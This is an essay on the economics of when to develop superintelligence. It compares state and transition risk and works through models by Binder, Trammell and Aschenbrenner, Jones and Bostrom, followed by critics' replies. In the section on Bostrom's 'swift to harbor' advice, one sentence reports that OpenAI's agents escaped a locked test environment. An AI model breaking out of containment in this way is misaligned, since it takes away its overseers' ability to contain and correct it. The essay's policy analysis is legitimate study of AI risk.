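Delay can also affect survival in two opposite ways. State risk is danger that accumulates for as long as a situation lasts, such as the danger of nuclear war while countries have nuclear weapons. Transition risk is danger that people face once, when they move to a new situation, such as a world with superintelligent AI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) credits the distinction to Bostrom and the term "transition risk" to Toby Ord.

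Suppose the AI transition has a 10% chance of destroying humanity if it happens now, and ten years of safety work would cut that to 7%. Suppose also that other dangers, such as war and engineered pandemics, have a 0.2% chance of destroying humanity each year until advanced AI removes them. The ten-year wait costs about two percentage points of survival:

0.998^10 × 0.93 ≈ 0.91

The chance of survival therefore rises from 90% to about 91%. But if the background danger is 0.5% a year, the chance of survival falls to about 88%. The two effects cancel out when the background danger is about 0.33% a year.

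The best delay may be shorter than ten years, because people tend to make the easiest safety improvements first. If the first two years of delay cut the transition risk from 10% to 8%, a two-year delay raises the chance of survival from 90% to 91%, even with a background danger of 0.5% a year. In Binder's model, people should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of survival more than that year's background danger lowers it.

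The calculation also assumes that AI ends the background danger. If nuclear weapons and engineered viruses would be just as dangerous after the transition, people would face those ten years of danger with or without a delay. Delay would then add no danger to offset the fall from 10% to 7%.

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also warns that even larger risks would be rational for people who value only their own survival, so giving them better safety techniques could lead them to launch sooner rather than more safely.

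### When faster progress is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that even people who care only about humanity's survival should often want faster technological progress. In their simplest model, the danger in any year depends only on the level of technology. If X is the sum of all the yearly dangers, then

chance of survival = exp(−X)

Suppose the world has to pass through a stage that lasts 50 years and carries a risk of 0.2% a year. The chance of surviving it is about 90%. If technology advances twice as fast and the annual risk stays the same, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 95%. Stopping halfway is the worst option, because the risk would never end. Even at 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving for a thousand years would be only 37%, and for five thousand years less than 1%.

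This helps only if more advanced technology eventually makes the world safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect that it will because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives become more valuable, so they sacrifice more for safety. The yearly risk therefore rises with technology at first and then falls, which they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets's similar curve for inequality. In their simulation, the risk is now 0.1% a year and begins to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's simulated chance of long-term survival is 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

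This only partly supports Andreessen's position. In the model, faster progress is safer partly because society gets richer sooner, and a richer society regulates dangerous technology strictly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that their paper does not support opponents of such regulation, and they mention Andreessen by name.

The result also requires protective technologies and policies to speed up as much as dangerous ones. If safety measures don't speed up too, faster technology can reduce the chance of survival, in one of the paper's examples to zero. AI is unlikely to speed everything up equally, since it helps with software much more than with building vaccine factories or passing laws. A comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an earlier draft of the paper, raises Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that extra computing power helps people build unsafe AI more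 than it helps them build safe AI. If he is right, general economic growth makes the AI transition more dangerous.

Transition risk needs a different calculation, because the danger comes from developing a technology and not from living with it. Suppose the yearly danger is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly danger by 2^ζ but halves the time, so

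total danger at double speed / total danger before = 2^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk, since drawing balls from Bostrom's urn faster only brings the black ball sooner. If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed increases the total risk by 41%, and if it is 0.5, the total falls by 29%. For AI, ζ is probably above 1 if developers start work on each new model before they understand the last one. Society could still offset some of the extra danger by taking more precautions.

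In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest speed is typically above zero and may be high. A passage quoted in the blog post *Strategy* (2026) explains why the fastest possible speed may still not be the safest. If danger rises disproportionately with the pace of experiments, then beyond some point going faster adds more transition risk than it removes state risk. Even so, stopping for ever isn't the safest choice while any state risk remains.

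### How much danger growth is worth

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity each year people use it. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year and, judging by what people pay to avoid deadly risks, values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times as much. In the model, people should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% risk of extinction then cancels out the 10% gain.

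How soon they reach that point depends on γ (gamma), economists' measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than an average American's life today. People should then stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have accepted a 4% risk. If the danger is 2% a year instead of 1%, they should never start, with either value of γ.

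In a second model, people choose between adopting AI and never having it, and they face the danger only once, when they adopt it. The table shows the largest extinction risk they should accept. In the last column, AI also halves the death rate, which raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and longer lives |
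|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% |

For γ of 2 or 3, even extreme abundance alone justifies very little risk. Longer lives justify much more, because extra years lose value more slowly than extra goods. The accelerationist case is therefore much stronger if it rests on medicine than on cheap goods. Jones adds that poor people may rationally accept more risk than rich people, since extra consumption is worth more to them.

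With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if it does. The second result seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*, mainly because Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, so rejecting AI now means never getting the longer lives. Someone who cared about the distant future would usually prefer to get them 50 years later at a lower risk.

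Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety work reduces the danger. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The A.I. Dilemma* adds this possibility to the model, and corrected results from August 2025 favour a pause in some cases. Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people disagree, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing.

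### Bostrom's case for people alive now

More than 20 years after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2026) returned to the person-affecting view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. A patient with severe heart disease is unlikely to die on any particular day, but the danger adds up, so an operation that might kill the patient can still be the better choice. He argues that without superintelligence, everyone alive today will die within a few decades anyway.

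In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately increases life expectancy if

(1 − chance that AI kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any chance below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. A 20-year wait for the treatments would lower the limit only from 97% to about 95%, so slow medical trials matter much less than the size of the eventual gain.

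Bostrom then lets people wait while safety work reduces the danger by a fixed percentage each year. His formula gives these delays:

| Danger if launched today | 1% less danger each year | 10% less | 50% less | 90% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no delay | no delay | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
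| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the danger is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. Waiting achieves little if safety improves very slowly, and a short delay is enough if it improves very fast.

These delays are too short because Bostrom assumes that everyone, whatever their age, has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. In reality about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. By a rough calculation with realistic death rates, the best delay for a 20% danger that falls by a tenth each year is around ten years instead of eight months. If the danger halves each year, the best delay rises only from 2.6 years to about four.

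Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test the real system and use it to help with safety research. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would base the length of the pause on the results of safety tests, because a pause of fixed length would end on schedule even if the tests found problems.

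Amodei saw little point in slowing down in 2023, and he gives a similar reason for favoring it now. But the advice assumes that a system is fairly safe until its developers launch it. OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment, and companies already use unreleased models to build their successors. Much of the danger could therefore arise before the planned pause begins.

### Replies to Bostrom

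The most obvious reply is that future generations count too, and Bostrom doesn't deny it. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that anyone who wants to know the best timeline overall must consider important factors that the paper leaves out. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be his says he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. The newsletter *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) summarised the argument as "we should go for it", but Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

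The mathematician Olle Häggström is more critical of Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads it as mostly favouring a rush and calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was 58 when he wrote this, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be more impatient than most people, but he mentions the possibility that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65.

The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient chooses to risk their own life, whereas an AI company would risk everyone's, including the lives of people who would refuse. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ. A healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for AI to become safer, while the old, the sick and the poor have less time and less to lose. A government that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore want to move faster.

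People may also value very long lives less than the model assumes. If 1,400 years are worth only twice as much as 40, the acceptable risk falls from 97% to 50%. Some people think that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years, and Bostrom accepts that this view would justify much longer delays. He rejects it because he thinks old age seems less worth having mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, most old people want to live. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest of it in excellent health.

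Another reply is that superintelligence may not be the only way to extend lives. Bostrom considers a case in which other medical advances are about to cut age-related decline by 90%. Most people alive today could then accept a 50-year wait for safer AI. He doesn't estimate how likely such advances are, although their likelihood could change his conclusion more than most of the numbers he varies. If specialised AI could produce these advances, governments could speed up medical AI and slow down general AI, and people alive today would benefit from both.

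Bostrom himself warns that a pause could move research to the military or to less careful countries, or let chips and algorithms improve until a sudden leap followed. A temporary ban could also become permanent. These dangers depend on how governments design a pause, so they count much more against a badly designed pause than against a short delay by a company that is ahead of its rivals.

### Disagreements about values and about facts

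People can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about how fast to develop it. The table shows a person's chance of being alive after the transition. It uses the earlier example of a ten-year delay that cuts the transition risk from 10% to 7%, with a background danger of 0.2% a year, and adds ordinary deaths.

| Whose survival | No delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 90% | 91% |
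| A 20-year-old with a 99% chance of reaching 30 | 90% | 90% |
| An average person alive today | 90% | 84% |
| An 80-year-old with a one-in-three chance of reaching 90 | 90% | 30% |

Someone who wants humanity to last should choose the delay, while someone who wants as many people alive today as possible to reach the new era should not. No experiment can settle which of them is right, how much weight to give the distant future, or whether the worst off should count for more.

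Other disagreements are about innovation. The 80-year-old has a reason to hurry, and so accept a 10% chance of dying this year, only if AI will soon lengthen lives. Jones's results for γ of 2 or 3 also depend on this. For humanity as a whole, it matters more whether AI would end other dangers, and whether protective technologies would speed up as much as dangerous ones.

The case for delay also depends on how much safer each year of waiting makes the transition, which nobody has measured. Waiting makes AI safer only if people use the time for safety research, better defences or agreements between countries. If ten years passed and the transition risk was still 10%, every figure in the right-hand column would be below 90%, including humanity's.
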